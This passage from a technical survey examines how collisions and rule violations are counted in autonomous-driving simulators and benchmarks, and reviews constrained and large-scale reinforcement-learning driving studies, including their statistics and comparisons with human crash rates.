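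CARLA's weights reflect what the car hit but not how hard. They also imply that hitting a pedestrian is as bad as running two and a half red lights, and CARLA's criteria do not explain this ratio.

### Whose fault a collision is

Some benchmarks count a collision only if the tested car caused it. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one called AlpaSim, which reconstructs real scenes from recordings and draws what the car's camera would see as it moves. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, or strays 4 metres or more sideways from its route. Otherwise the score rises in proportion to the car's progress and reaches 1 when the car covers 80 per cent of the distance that the human driver covered. Traffic-light violations don't affect the score.

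The invented drive scores zero in AlpaSim because the car spent three seconds on the verge. If it had spent that time in a neighbouring lane, less than 4 metres from its route, the drive would score 1, assuming the scorer attributes the rear-end collision to the other driver.

The table compares the invented drive with two others. In the second drive, the car is at fault for hitting a pedestrian but does everything else correctly over the same 10 kilometres. In the third, the car never moves.

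| Rule | Invented drive | Hits one pedestrian | Never moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All collisions | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At-fault collisions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| MetaDrive cost (lower is better) | 35, or 6 if the verge ends the drive | 0 with the printed function | 0 |
| CARLA 2.0 score | 42 | 50 | 0 |
| CARLA 2.1 score | 47.5 | 50 | 0 |
| AlpaSim score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most people would consider the second drive the worst of the three. Only the count of at-fault collisions ranks it alone in last place. Both CARLA versions rank it first, and MetaDrive's printed function ties it with the parked car.

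Gao and colleagues also show how hard it is to interpret an at-fault count. They retrained the part of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, that chooses a path. They used imitation and correction rather than reinforcement learning, but the same counting rules apply. They trained the final policy with three different random seeds and tested each version on 433 scenes. The three versions had 44 at-fault frontal collisions in total. In left turns, 9 of the 10 collisions were with crossing or oncoming traffic, while in right turns, 7 of the 12 were with standing vehicles.

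For 35 of the 44 collisions, Gao and colleagues knew when the human driver had reached the same place. In 31 of these the policy arrived earlier, typically by about two seconds. At 10 metres per second, two seconds is 20 metres, enough to put a car in the path of a vehicle that the human had let pass.

These tests use log replay, so the other cars follow their recorded paths and don't brake for a car that arrives early. On a real road, some of the 44 collisions would have been near misses. The fault rule probably still assigns blame correctly in most of them, since a driver who turns across oncoming traffic and relies on others to brake has failed to give way. But the count does not measure how often the policy would crash among drivers who react. The early arrivals may come partly from the training, which sped the car up where it lagged behind but never taught it to slow down. Gao and colleagues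 did not test this separately.

If the car falls behind its recorded timing, a replayed vehicle behind it can run into it. MetaDrive calls such collisions unreasonable and recommends traffic that reacts unless the policy follows the recorded path exactly. A rule that ignores hits from behind leaves these collisions out of the count, but it also leaves out crashes the car causes by braking hard for a shadow.

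Benchmarks assign fault with a few lines of code, often based on which part of each vehicle made contact, and the result can conflict with other standards. Suppose a car leaves a slip road and pulls in 10 metres ahead of a faster lorry, which hits it. The lorry is at fault under a rule based on the point of contact, but the car is at fault under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) because it left the lorry too little room. A court could also consider whether the lorry driver was speeding or looking at a phone. Developers who tune a policy only on at-fault collisions will miss crashes that the policy provokes but the rule attributes to others, so they also need the count of all collisions.

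A total can also hide which kind of failure changed. Gao and colleagues' policy, first trained on human recordings, scored zero in 91 scenes before training in the simulator and in 35 on average afterwards. Drives that left the road or the route fell from 56 to 16, but at-fault frontal collisions stayed at 15. That low collision count was due to both the policy and a hand-written rule that limits the car's speed behind other vehicles. When the researchers removed the rule, frontal collisions rose to 76.

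### Low counts from cars that hardly drive

A car that barely moves has few collisions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, measured this effect on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short routes in CARLA. They left an existing path-proposing network unchanged and added an optimizer that adjusts each path, weighing progress along the route against closeness to other road users. They then removed the progress term and repeated the test on 36 routes.

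| | With progress term | Without progress term |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 10 | 2 |
| Collisions per km | 3.18 | 0.79 |
| Completed routes | 22 | 15 |
| Mean speed | 2.43 m/s | 1.64 m/s |
| Driving score | 63.57 | 53.13 |

The version without the progress term appears four times as safe if judged only by its collision rate. Hu and colleagues advise caution, because a stalled car may never reach the place where the conflict happens. Dividing collisions by distance driven does not solve this. If a route has 400 metres of empty road before a difficult junction, a car that stops just short of the junction is still credited with 400 metres of safe driving.

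The samples are also small. The rates imply that the two versions drove only about 3.1 and 2.5 kilometres. If their true collision rates were equal and 12 collisions were spread at random over the combined distance, the slower version would have two or fewer about 4 per cent of the time. The evidence is clearer for the loss of progress than for the gain in safety.

Hu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by removing a different part of the system, a check that rejects any path predicted to overlap with another road user. Collisions rose from 10 to 17 without the check, while the distance driven changed by less than 0.2 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in collisions about one time in four.

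When a system drives further, the total count understates the improvement. On all 220 Bench2Drive routes, adding the optimizer and a layer that controls speed and braking reduced collisions from 117 to 97, or 17 per cent. The improved system also drove about 17 kilometres, compared with the original network's 14, so collisions per kilometre fell from 8.19 to 5.62, or 31 per cent.

Gao and colleagues found the same problem in HUGSIM, another simulator based on reconstructed scenes. Unmodified openpilot scored highest of the seven systems on avoiding collisions (0.819) and on time to collision (TTC, 0.792), but it completed only 22 per cent of its routes. Retraining raised completion to 54 per cent and lowered the two safety scores to 0.771 and 0.724. The researchers left the unmodified version out of the ranking because it often stalled. CARLA and AlpaSim avoid the problem by including progress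 in the score, but a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell whether a system improved by driving more safely or by driving farther.

### Near misses and time to collision

The rules of MetaDrive and the CARLA leaderboard do not count near misses. If a self-driving car runs a red light and a crossing car passes half a second later, the near miss does not affect the score. Testers who want to count near misses have to define them, usually as a time-to-collision (TTC) below some threshold.

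Very different situations can fall below the same time-to-collision (TTC) threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds. A car 1.4 metres behind another and closing at 1 metre per second has a TTC of 1.4 seconds, and so does a car 28 metres behind and closing at 20 metres per second. If the vehicle in front keeps its speed, the deceleration needed to avoid a collision is the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. The first car needs 0.36 m/s², which passengers would barely notice, and the second needs 7.1 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

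A TTC threshold also misses close following at similar speeds. A car 5 metres behind another on a motorway and closing at 1 metre per second has a TTC of 5 seconds, well above the threshold. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does the same half a second later, they collide about 1.2 seconds after the front car starts braking.

Time to collision (TTC) may not exist when two cars' paths cross. If one car clears a junction 0.2 seconds before another arrives, their current motion never leads to a collision, so there is no TTC to compare with a threshold. Testers can instead measure the time between the first car leaving the crossing point and the second reaching it.

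The number of TTC near misses also depends on whether we count steps or events. If TTC stays below the threshold for 1.2 seconds, that is one event but twelve steps of 0.1 seconds. Sensor noise can briefly push TTC below the threshold when nothing is wrong. For this reason, the emergency brake in Hu and colleagues' system acts only when TTC has stayed low for several consecutive readings. A near-miss count needs a similar rule, along with a threshold and the minimum speed at which the threshold applies.

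### What makes two counts comparable

A paper should report the number of each kind of event, the distance driven, and how many routes the policy attempted and completed, so that readers can calculate rates per kilometre or per route. Readers also need to know what ends a drive, how long a time step is, whether repeated contact with the same vehicle counts once, and which version of the scoring rules applied.

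The difficulty of the traffic matters as much. In MetaDrive, a traffic density of 0.1 produces an average of 8 vehicles per map, and 0.5 produces about 43. Zhang and colleagues doubled the density used in the original MetaDrive paper, so their costs are not comparable with earlier ones even though the cost function is the same. For recorded scenes, a paper should state whether the other vehicles react and how the scorer assigns fault.

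Different benchmarks can rank the same systems differently. Gao and colleagues' comparison includes six systems with scores under the original formula of NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark. DrivoR had the highest, at 93.7, but in the AlpaSim simulator it scored zero in 217 of 433 scenes. Gao and colleagues point out that DrivoR had never trained in AlpaSim, so unfamiliar images may explain part of the failure.

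A small gain in score may only reflect variation between training runs. The three versions of Gao and colleagues' policy scored 0.908, 0.912 and 0.902. The researchers treated differences as unresolved if they were no larger than 0.020 between three-seed averages, or 0.034 between single runs. They also reported that they had chosen their design using the same 433 scenes, which tends to make the final score better than it would be on new scenes.

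A composite score cannot replace the separate counts, because different violations can produce the same score. On a completed route, two collisions with vehicles result in a CARLA 2.1 score of 41.7, as does hitting a pedestrian combined with running a red light.

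## Simulator experiments with explicit safety constraints

In a controlled experiment, researchers train policies with different safety constraints, run them in the same simulator and compare their violations. Early benchmarks such as *SafeRL-Kit* compared ways of keeping the average safety cost near a fixed limit. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 instead give the policy or its constraint more information about the current situation.

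*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) adds a forecast of upcoming violations to the policy's observations. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also uses a forecast, to choose which of two policies drives at junctions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) checks every action against a safe distance. Li and colleagues' risk-sensitive policy for junctions without traffic lights has a safety filter whose strictness depends on how uncertain the policy is.

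| Study | Simulator | Constraint | Compared with | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keswani and Bhattacharyya | MetaDrive | Limit on expected cost, value not stated | Five training methods without the forecast | 4 |
| Rong and colleagues | SUMO | Limit on a predicted "fear cost", and forced braking in emergencies | 14 other methods | 3 |
| Yan and colleagues | CARLA | Safe distance to four neighbours at every step | Six other methods and human drivers | Not stated |
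| Li and colleagues | highway-env | Minimum distances at every step, enforced by a filter | Seven other methods | 3 |

### Forecasting violations

A collision is recorded as a violation only when it happens, so the training algorithm has to infer which earlier action led to it. Keswani and Bhattacharyya train a second network to make this easier. After each drive, their program labels every time step with the number of steps left until the next violation, up to 60 (six seconds at MetaDrive's default setting). The network learns to predict this number from the current observation, as probabilities for 30 intervals of two steps each. The policy receives these probabilities along with its sensor readings. A parked van and a braking bus produce different sensor readings, but both can lead to a high predicted probability of a violation within two seconds, so what the policy learns from one should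 help with the other.

The experiments tested the forecast with five constrained training methods, including Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and two that use a Lagrange multiplier. The scenes came from recordings by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives. For each source, the policies trained on 5,000 scenes and then drove in 1,000 others, among vehicles that reacted to them. Each time step in which the car was in a collision or off the road added 2 to the scene's cost. The table gives the average cost per scene and the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination, without and with the forecast.

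| Training method | Waymo cost | Waymo success | nuPlan cost | nuPlan success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88 → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79 → 78% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81 → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72 → 66% |
| TRPO with a PID multiplier | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67 → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52 → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82 → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92 → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89 → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78 → 85% |

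The forecast lowered the cost in seven of the ten comparisons, raised the success rate in six, and did both in four. P3O was the only method that improved on both measures with both sets of scenes. The cost more than doubled with the PID multiplier on nuPlan.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe the statistically significant improvements as large, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.86 for success and 0.70 to 0.83 for cost. They define the effect size as the test statistic z divided by the square root of the number of scenes. For PPO on Waymo, where success rose from 81 to 90 per cent, they report 0.85, but their definition gives at most 0.30. The test ignores scenes in which both versions had the same result, so for a net gain of 90 successes in 1,000 scenes, z is largest when exactly 90 scenes changed, all for the better. This gives z = √90 ≈ 9.5 and an effect size of 9.5/√1000 ≈ 0.30. They may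 have divided by the number of scenes that changed instead. The success rates and costs are therefore a better guide than the effect sizes. The test also treats the scenes as the repeated measurements, so it does not show how much the results vary between the four training runs.

These comparisons show the effect of adding the forecast, but not its cause. The policy might benefit from the warning or just from extra processing of its sensor data. Giving the policy forecasts from unrelated scenes would separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

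Rong and colleagues removed parts of their system one by one. In the full system, several networks predict how traffic would develop after a possible action. The system combines the predicted collision risk and the uncertainty of the predictions into one number, called fear. When fear is low, a long-term policy weighs reward against a cost based on fear. When fear is high, a short-term policy takes over, and the system makes the car brake at least as hard as the most threatening nearby vehicle requires. For example, if a vehicle is 20 metres away, the gap is closing at 10 m/s and the minimum gap is 2 metres, the required braking is 10²/(2 × 18), or about 2.8 m/s².

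They counted every episode without a collision as a success and averaged the success rates over three rounds of 150 episodes, so the number of collisions can be calculated from those rates. The results below are for a junction scene with oncoming traffic and a car that suddenly turns in from the side.

| Version | Collisions in 450 episodes |
|---|---|
| Full system | 11 |
| Long-term policy only | 12 |
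| Long-term policy without the fear cost | 29 |
| Short-term policy only | 30 |
| Short-term policy without its limits on actions | 81 |

The fear cost and the limits on actions clearly reduced collisions. Switching between the policies prevented only one more collision than using the long-term policy alone, but shortened the average trip from 29.8 to 22.3 seconds.

Rong and colleagues argue that a constraint should change with the situation, but none of these versions replaces the changing cost with a fixed one. The nearest comparison is with FNI-RL, an earlier method whose fear signal depends only on the present state. In their hardest scene, FNI-RL had about 29 collisions and the full system had 13. FNI-RL also differs in other ways, so the changing constraint may not explain the whole gap. SafeAuto, the best competing system in that scene, had 15 collisions but kept a longer median time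 to collision than the full system (1.31 seconds against 1.10).

### Checking every action

Yan and colleagues' policy chooses whether to speed up, slow down, hold speed or change lane. At every step, a formula checks the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind in the car's own lane and the next one. For example, if only the gap ahead in its own lane is too short, the car must slow down or change lane.

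When the check rejects the policy's choice, a second network chooses from the remaining three actions. If the check rejects that too, a third network chooses from the remaining two. Covering every combination takes eleven networks, each trained for its own set of actions. The replacement should therefore be better than the second choice of a network trained with all four actions. The reward reinforces the check, because the car gets no reward while a relevant gap is too short.

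The check always allows at least one action, even when no action has been shown to be safe. If all four gaps are too short, the car holds its speed. The method therefore gives a weaker safety guarantee than filters for which researchers have proved that a safe action exists.

The researchers measured each part's contribution in *adversarial* traffic, where vehicles in the next lane sometimes force their way across. When the car came close, an aggressive driver did this with a probability of one in nine and a cautious driver with a probability of one in 27. The full system collided in 7.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 12.9 per cent without the special reward and 61.2 per cent without the set of eleven networks.

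Removing the extra networks may also have removed the action check, so the last figure may overstate how much the networks matter. A simpler system in the same study, with one network, a similar check and the same rules for vehicles partway between lanes, collided in 12.5 per cent of episodes. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the check and the lane rules. The extra networks and the special reward together seem to lower the collision rate by about five percentage points.

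In the junction study, the filter uses a control barrier function, which can make a car wait indefinitely in dense traffic if its settings are fixed. Li and colleagues therefore train five networks to predict the range of possible rewards for each action, and measure uncertainty from the disagreement between the networks and the spread of the bad outcomes. The filter loosens its constraint when uncertainty is below the 95th percentile and tightens it above that level. In situations like those used to set the threshold, the constraint is so looser than the standard one about 95 per cent of the time, and the usual proof does not cover a loosened constraint.

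The next table shows results for trips to random destinations. An episode ends in a violation if the car collides or breaks a traffic rule, and it counts as frozen if the car runs out of time because it made too little progress.

| Version | Arrived | Froze | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on average outcomes, no filter | 78.9% | 5.9% | 15.2% |
| Trained on worst outcomes, no filter | 89.4% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
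| Fixed filter | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% |
| Adaptive filter | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% |

Training on the worst outcomes reduced violations, and adding the adaptive filter reduced them further. Compared with the fixed filter, the adaptive one kept the car moving but had almost the same violation rate. A constraint loosened by the same amount at all times might also have kept the car moving, so the experiment does not show that the filter needs to measure uncertainty. The fixed filter may also have had unfavourable settings. For at least one type of barrier, the researchers chose the settings that gave the fewest violations, and this criterion favours settings that stop the car.

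For comparison, an ordinary Lagrange multiplier method had violations in 12.4 per cent of these trips and froze in 13.1 per cent.

### Violations during training and afterwards

The motorway study reports collisions both during training and in tests of the finished policy, and the two can differ enormously.

| Traffic and method | Training episodes with a collision | Test episodes with a collision |
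|---|---|---|
| Merging, no constraint | 100% | 2.7% |
| Merging, Lagrange multiplier | 15.4% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial two-lane road, one network with an action check | 24.5% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial two-lane road, full system | 0% | 7.1% |

The unconstrained merging policy crashed in every training episode but rarely afterwards, though it completed only 59.3 per cent of its merges. The multiplier method crashed much less than the unconstrained policy in training but far more in the test. A low number of crashes in training is therefore poor evidence that the finished policy is safe.

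Yan and colleagues conclude that their system avoids collisions during and after training, but in the tests it avoided all collisions only in ordinary traffic. In adversarial traffic, it had no collisions during training but collided in 7.1 per cent of test episodes, and they do not explain the difference.

Few violations in training can also mean that the policy is learning little. In the junction study, the car committed fewer violations early in training with the fixed filter than with the adaptive one because it hardly moved. It gathered little experience of traffic and kept freezing. With the adaptive filter, the policy learned to cross.

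Rong and colleagues appear to calculate their success rates from the training episodes. If so, the 450 episodes include mistakes by partly trained policies, and the rates could understate the finished policy's safety. Testing that policy with learning switched off would show whether they do.

### New places, denser traffic and noisy sensors

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also tested the nuPlan-trained policies on Waymo scenes, and vice versa, without further training. They conclude that the forecast helps policies transfer, but the averages over the five training methods are mixed.

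| Training → test | Success without forecast | Success with forecast | Cost without forecast | Cost with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo → Waymo | 81% | 88% | 1.95 | 1.43 |
| nuPlan → Waymo | 71% | 73% | 3.68 | 3.20 |
| nuPlan → nuPlan | 75% | 75% | 2.42 | 2.78 |
| Waymo → nuPlan | 70% | 66% | 4.08 | 2.41 |

With the forecast, the average cost after transfer was lower in both directions, but success fell more. When the policies had trained on the other set, success fell by 15 percentage points on Waymo scenes and 9 on nuPlan scenes, compared with 10 and 5 without the forecast. The drop was smaller for policies trained on Waymo scenes, which contain more vehicles, longer routes and more junctions.

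They recommend PPO with a multiplier and the forecast for safety-critical use, because the forecast lowered cost in every comparison. Part of this reduction may come from the policy driving less. When the policy moved from nuPlan to Waymo scenes, the forecast cut its cost from 3.49 to 1.45, but average route completion also fell, from 73 to 37 per cent. The cost per completed route length fell by only about 18 per cent.

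To imitate poor sensor data, the researchers added random errors to the simulated lidar readings in 500 Waymo scenes per noise level. Without the forecast, CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise levels, but with it the cost stayed below 3 at every level tested. The forecast also made the policy's actions vary less when the researchers added noise to the same observations. This fits their explanation that the forecast steadies the policy, though steady actions can still be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one simple kind of noise. Real sensors also fail in other ways, such as missing a pedestrian.

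The junction study's harder test raised traffic density from 20 to 30 vehicles per kilometre and made every trip a left turn across oncoming traffic. The adaptive filter's violation rate rose from 4.5 to 7.9 per cent, and the ordinary multiplier method's rose from 12.4 to 23.1 per cent. The filter still had the lower rate, but its original 4.5 per cent does not carry over to busier junctions.

### Constraints inferred from human driving

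In all four studies, engineers decided what counts as unsafe. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* instead infers the constraint from recordings of human drivers. It starts with a known reward, such as one for making progress, and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward but that the drivers avoided. If a policy trained on that reward follows other cars at 5 metres and the recorded drivers never come closer than 12 metres, the method infers that short gaps are forbidden. It then trains the policy again under the new constraint and repeats the comparison.

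A common way to formalize this is to assume that people choose drives with a higher reward more often, but never choose forbidden ones. The probability of a drive τ is then

$$P(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{r(\tau)}\,\mathbf{1}[\tau\ \text{is allowed}]$$

where r(τ) is the total reward, the last factor is 1 for an allowed drive and 0 for a forbidden one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the model expects tailgating in 20 per cent of drives, but none of 100 recorded drivers tailgates. Forbidding it makes each recorded drive 1.25 times as probable, and the whole set about five billion times as probable, so the method adds the constraint.

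A single tailgater among the 100 drivers would reverse this result. The constraint would give that drive a probability of zero, so the method would have to allow tailgating or discard the recording. Real recordings contain apparent violations. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya replayed Waymo's recordings of human drives, the simulator registered the car as off the road in 2 per cent of scenes. Map errors may explain some of these cases, but the method would still have to handle them.

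Designers can make the constraint softer by penalizing tailgating instead of forbidding it. In the example, the inferred penalty is about 3.2 in reward units with one tailgater in 100 and falls to about 0.8 with ten, although tailgating is just as dangerous. A policy trained on such data can learn that speeding is acceptable on roads where most people speed.

Discarding rare behaviour does not solve the problem, because some rare behaviour is correct. If 1 per cent of drivers move onto the verge to let an ambulance through and 10 per cent speed, a rule that ignores anything done by fewer than 5 per cent of drivers would allow speeding and forbid making way for the ambulance. It is safer to write down known laws and physical limits, and use the recordings to learn unwritten conventions, such as how much room people leave when they merge.

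### Comparison with human crash rates

None of the cost limits in these experiments is based on a human crash rate. A fear cost or a safe distance has no fixed relation to crashes per kilometre, and a limit cannot be compared with a crash rate if its value is not stated. The measured violations are far too frequent for real roads. In the Waymo scenes, P3O with the forecast had the lowest rate of leaving the road, at 9 per cent. The recorded routes averaged about 130 metres and the policy completed 68 per cent of that distance, so it left the road roughly once per kilometre. At the simulated junction, the best system had a violation in about one in 22 trips.

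In the motorway study, Yan and colleagues recorded no collisions in 1,000 test episodes in ordinary multi-lane traffic. Each episode lasted up to 40 seconds and the average speed was 7.34 metres per second, so the policy drove at most about 294 kilometres in total. The drunk teenage driver whom Knox and colleagues used as a yardstick crashes about once every 2,000 kilometres. If crashes happen at random, this driver would have an 86 per cent chance of covering 294 kilometres without one. The test was therefore too short to show that the policy drives more safely than this driver.

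A tester would need about 6,800 such episodes to expect one crash at the teenager's rate, and 3.4 million at a rate of one crash per million kilometres. The test was also easier than a real motorway in some respects, since the car never exceeded 36 km/h and received the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator. The collision rate in the multi-lane scenario rose from zero to 13.4 per cent when vehicles in the next lane sometimes forced their way across.

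## Experiments with crash penalties at large scale

Most of the largest experiments in training driving policies have no cost limit. Researchers instead deduct points for crashes, add points for progress, and rely on enormous amounts of simulated driving to make crashes rare. They have to test the finished policy to find out how often it crashes, because the reward's indifference point (the crash risk at which the expected penalty equals the gain from progress) does not show this.

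### Imitation, self-play and simple rewards

In the Waymo study *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) combined imitation with a crash penalty, using more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. Their policy learned to copy the human drivers and also received a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. They grouped the test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenes, which resemble most of the recordings. In the hardest group, the combined method had about 38 per cent fewer failures than imitation alone.

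*Self-play* trains a policy without human recordings. Every moving vehicle in the simulator runs the same policy, so the traffic improves as the policy does. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025) report training on 1.6 billion kilometres of such driving in a simulator called Gigaflow. The finished policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, defined as collisions or departures from the road (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026).

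In that test, the other cars were also driven by the policy. Gigaflow's policy did much worse in Waymax, a simulator that starts from Waymo's recordings. The other cars there followed the intelligent driver model, and the policy collided in 0.43 per cent of scenes. A scene lasts about nine seconds, so this is roughly one collision every 35 minutes of driving, or every 35 kilometres even at a steady 60 km/h.

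The distances of 35 kilometres and 3 million kilometres come from simulation and are not crash rates for real roads. The simulator registered a collision in 0.61 per cent of scenes even when it moved the car along the human driver's recorded path, because the simulated traffic around the car did not behave as the real traffic had. The difference between the two distances depends partly on the choice of scenes, but it also suggests how much a policy can benefit from traffic that drives exactly as it does.

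Gigaflow's policy also scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes. It had trained on CARLA's maps, and it received the exact positions of other road users, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it would drive on unfamiliar roads or with positions estimated from sensor data.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue that a simple reward makes training easier to scale. They found that a standard method failed to optimize a popular reward with many separate terms when each update used a large batch of data. Their own reward is based on route completion, the share of the route the car has covered. An infraction either multiplies the car's progress by a factor below 1 or ends the episode. Larger batches helped with this reward, and the team trained on 300 million samples in CARLA and 500 million in nuPlan. As with the original CARLA reward, lost progress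 alone does little to deter a crash near the end of a route.

### Random penalty weights on the streets of Tartu

Sisask and colleagues want to build a similar system for a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained their policies in PufferDrive, an open-source simulator that represents traffic as positions, speeds and lines instead of images. Their map contains 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode places 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in a square 200 metres wide and gives each one up to eight waypoints to reach. Pedestrians cross on fixed paths and do not react to the vehicles.

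A vehicle earns 0.25 points for each waypoint. If it hits another vehicle while travelling at v metres per second, it loses

$$C\,(1+0.1v)$$

where C is a penalty weight between 0 and 1. Hitting the edge of the road costs the same amount with a separate weight, and crossing a red light has a third weight. Smaller terms reward the vehicle for keeping to its lane and penalize harsh acceleration.

At 10 metres per second with a weight of 1, a collision subtracts 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 points, as much as eight waypoints add. The waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit, so the penalty cancels the reward from about 40 seconds of driving. When the weight is 0.5 or more, a collision also ends the drive, so the vehicle forfeits any later reward. With a weight of 0.1, the same collision subtracts 0.2 points, less than one waypoint adds, and the vehicle drives on.

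Each vehicle draws its penalty weights at random, and the network receives them as inputs. A single network can therefore drive carefully or recklessly depending on the weights, and the careful drivers get practice among reckless ones. For the tests, Sisask and colleagues set all the penalty weights to their maximum.

The collision weights changed how the vehicles drove. Late in training, 49 per cent of collisions involved at least one vehicle with a weight below 0.1. Only 19 per cent of pairs should include such a vehicle, so these pairs collided about four times as often as the others. The other vehicle's weight had little effect on how often they collided, which suggests that a careful driver has only a limited ability to avoid collisions with a careless one.

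The penalty weight affected how often vehicles left the road only when it was very low. Vehicles left the road about equally often at all tested weights above 0.25, so raising the weight further within that range would not have reduced these departures.

### Loopholes and missing rules

Sisask and colleagues' best policy collided about as rarely as Gigaflow's on the CARLA routes, but it scored far lower.

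| CARLA routes | Score, Tartu policy | Score, Gigaflow | Completed distance, Tartu policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 29 | 93 | 84% |
| LAV | 17 | 99 | 80% |
| Longest6 | 23 | 92 | 67% |

The policy's car collided with other vehicles 15 times and with a pedestrian once. In three of the vehicle collisions, another car hit it from behind, and in one, the cars were already touching when the route began.

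Many of the lost points came from red-light violations. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of these and attributed about 84 per cent to a difference between the two simulators. The training simulator penalizes a car for touching the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalizes a car that has passed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

In the remaining 16 per cent, the policy exploited a loophole in the training simulator, where the stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction. The car moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line, and ran the red light without a penalty. A higher penalty for crossing the line would only increase the incentive to take this detour.

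The policy also ignored stop signs, because the reward contained no penalty for driving over stop lines. There was no penalty because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop lines from give-way lines, and most are give-way lines. In 62 per cent of 117 stop-sign violations, the car didn't need to wait for another vehicle. In 24 per cent, it gave way but stopped before or after the sign. In the other 14 per cent, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

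To test whether the policy had learned priority rules, Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road met one waiting to join from a side road. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the scenes. When the researchers removed the stop lines from the policy's input, the order in which the cars went changed in only one scene. Both cars ran the same policy, so each behaved in ways the other had encountered throughout training. A human driver on the main road would expect the joining car to wait, so the same behaviour could cause a crash.

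The results were similar at pedestrian crossings. The policy stopped for 39 per cent of pedestrians waiting to cross. When pedestrians were already walking, it usually passed behind them, but in 15 per cent of cases it drove across in front of them. The collision penalty trained the policy to avoid contact but not to give way.

Some of these gaps are easy to fix. The designers could penalize running a red light wherever the car enters the junction. They have not yet found a general rule for determining whether a car yielded at a give-way line, and they suggest learning yielding behaviour from human drivers.

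An early version of the policy also had trouble in another simulator, CARLA, where the car steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. Sisask and colleagues solved this by changing the strength of each vehicle's steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent during training, without including these changes in the policy's input.

The second policy, which had a simpler network, hit vehicles more often than the first on all three sets of routes, even though it trained for 630 years of simulated driving and the first for only 57. Both networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's. Even at a constant 50 km/h, the first policy's 57 years of driving would come to about 25 million kilometres, less than 2 per cent of Gigaflow's total. The experiment therefore can't show whether Gigaflow's amount of training would have removed these faults.

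### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Self-play at this scale is impractical for a policy that works from camera images, because the simulator has to render every image. Developers usually train such a policy by imitation first and then improve it with much less reinforcement learning.

*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (Xiaomi's world-model team, 2026) trains a policy inside a *world model*, a network that generates the video the car's cameras would record. *PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from recorded images instead of generating them, and predicts how the surrounding traffic would react over the next two seconds. *SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to describe the risks in a scene before planning a path.

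| Study and policy | Training | Test | Measure | Without reinforcement learning | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Da Col and colleagues, policy given exact positions | PufferDrive | PufferDrive | Infractions per km | 4.0 | 0.29 |
| Da Col and colleagues, TransFuser (camera) | PufferDrive for its teacher, then AlpaSim | AlpaSim | Scenes with an at-fault collision | 10.2% | 23.4% |
| Da Col and colleagues, VaVAM (camera) | PufferDrive for its teacher, then AlpaSim | AlpaSim | Scenes with an at-fault collision | 18.6% | 13.5% |
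| Xiaomi's team | Xiaomi's world model | The same world model | Scenes with a collision | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Gao, Zhang and colleagues | Predicted traffic around recorded CARLA drives | CARLA | Collisions per km | 7.4 | 0.9 |
| Tian and colleagues | NAVSIM | NAVSIM | Score for avoiding at-fault collisions | 98.8 | 98.4 |

The first row gives the clearest comparison, because Da Col and colleagues tested the same network before and after reinforcement learning. Their reward adds points for progress along the route and deducts points at every step in which the car is in a collision or off the road. An infraction does not end the episode, so the policy can also learn to recover. Over 22 million episodes, the distance between infractions rose from 0.25 to 3.47 kilometres. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements in both training and testing.

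Training on camera images for millions of episodes would take too much computation, so Da Col and colleagues first trained a teacher policy in PufferDrive, using exact positions instead. The camera policy then drove in AlpaSim and, at each point it reached, learned to copy the path the teacher would take from there. In a test of the same approach without cameras, the student policy needed about 6,800 episodes to reach 95 per cent of the teacher's score, while direct reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million.

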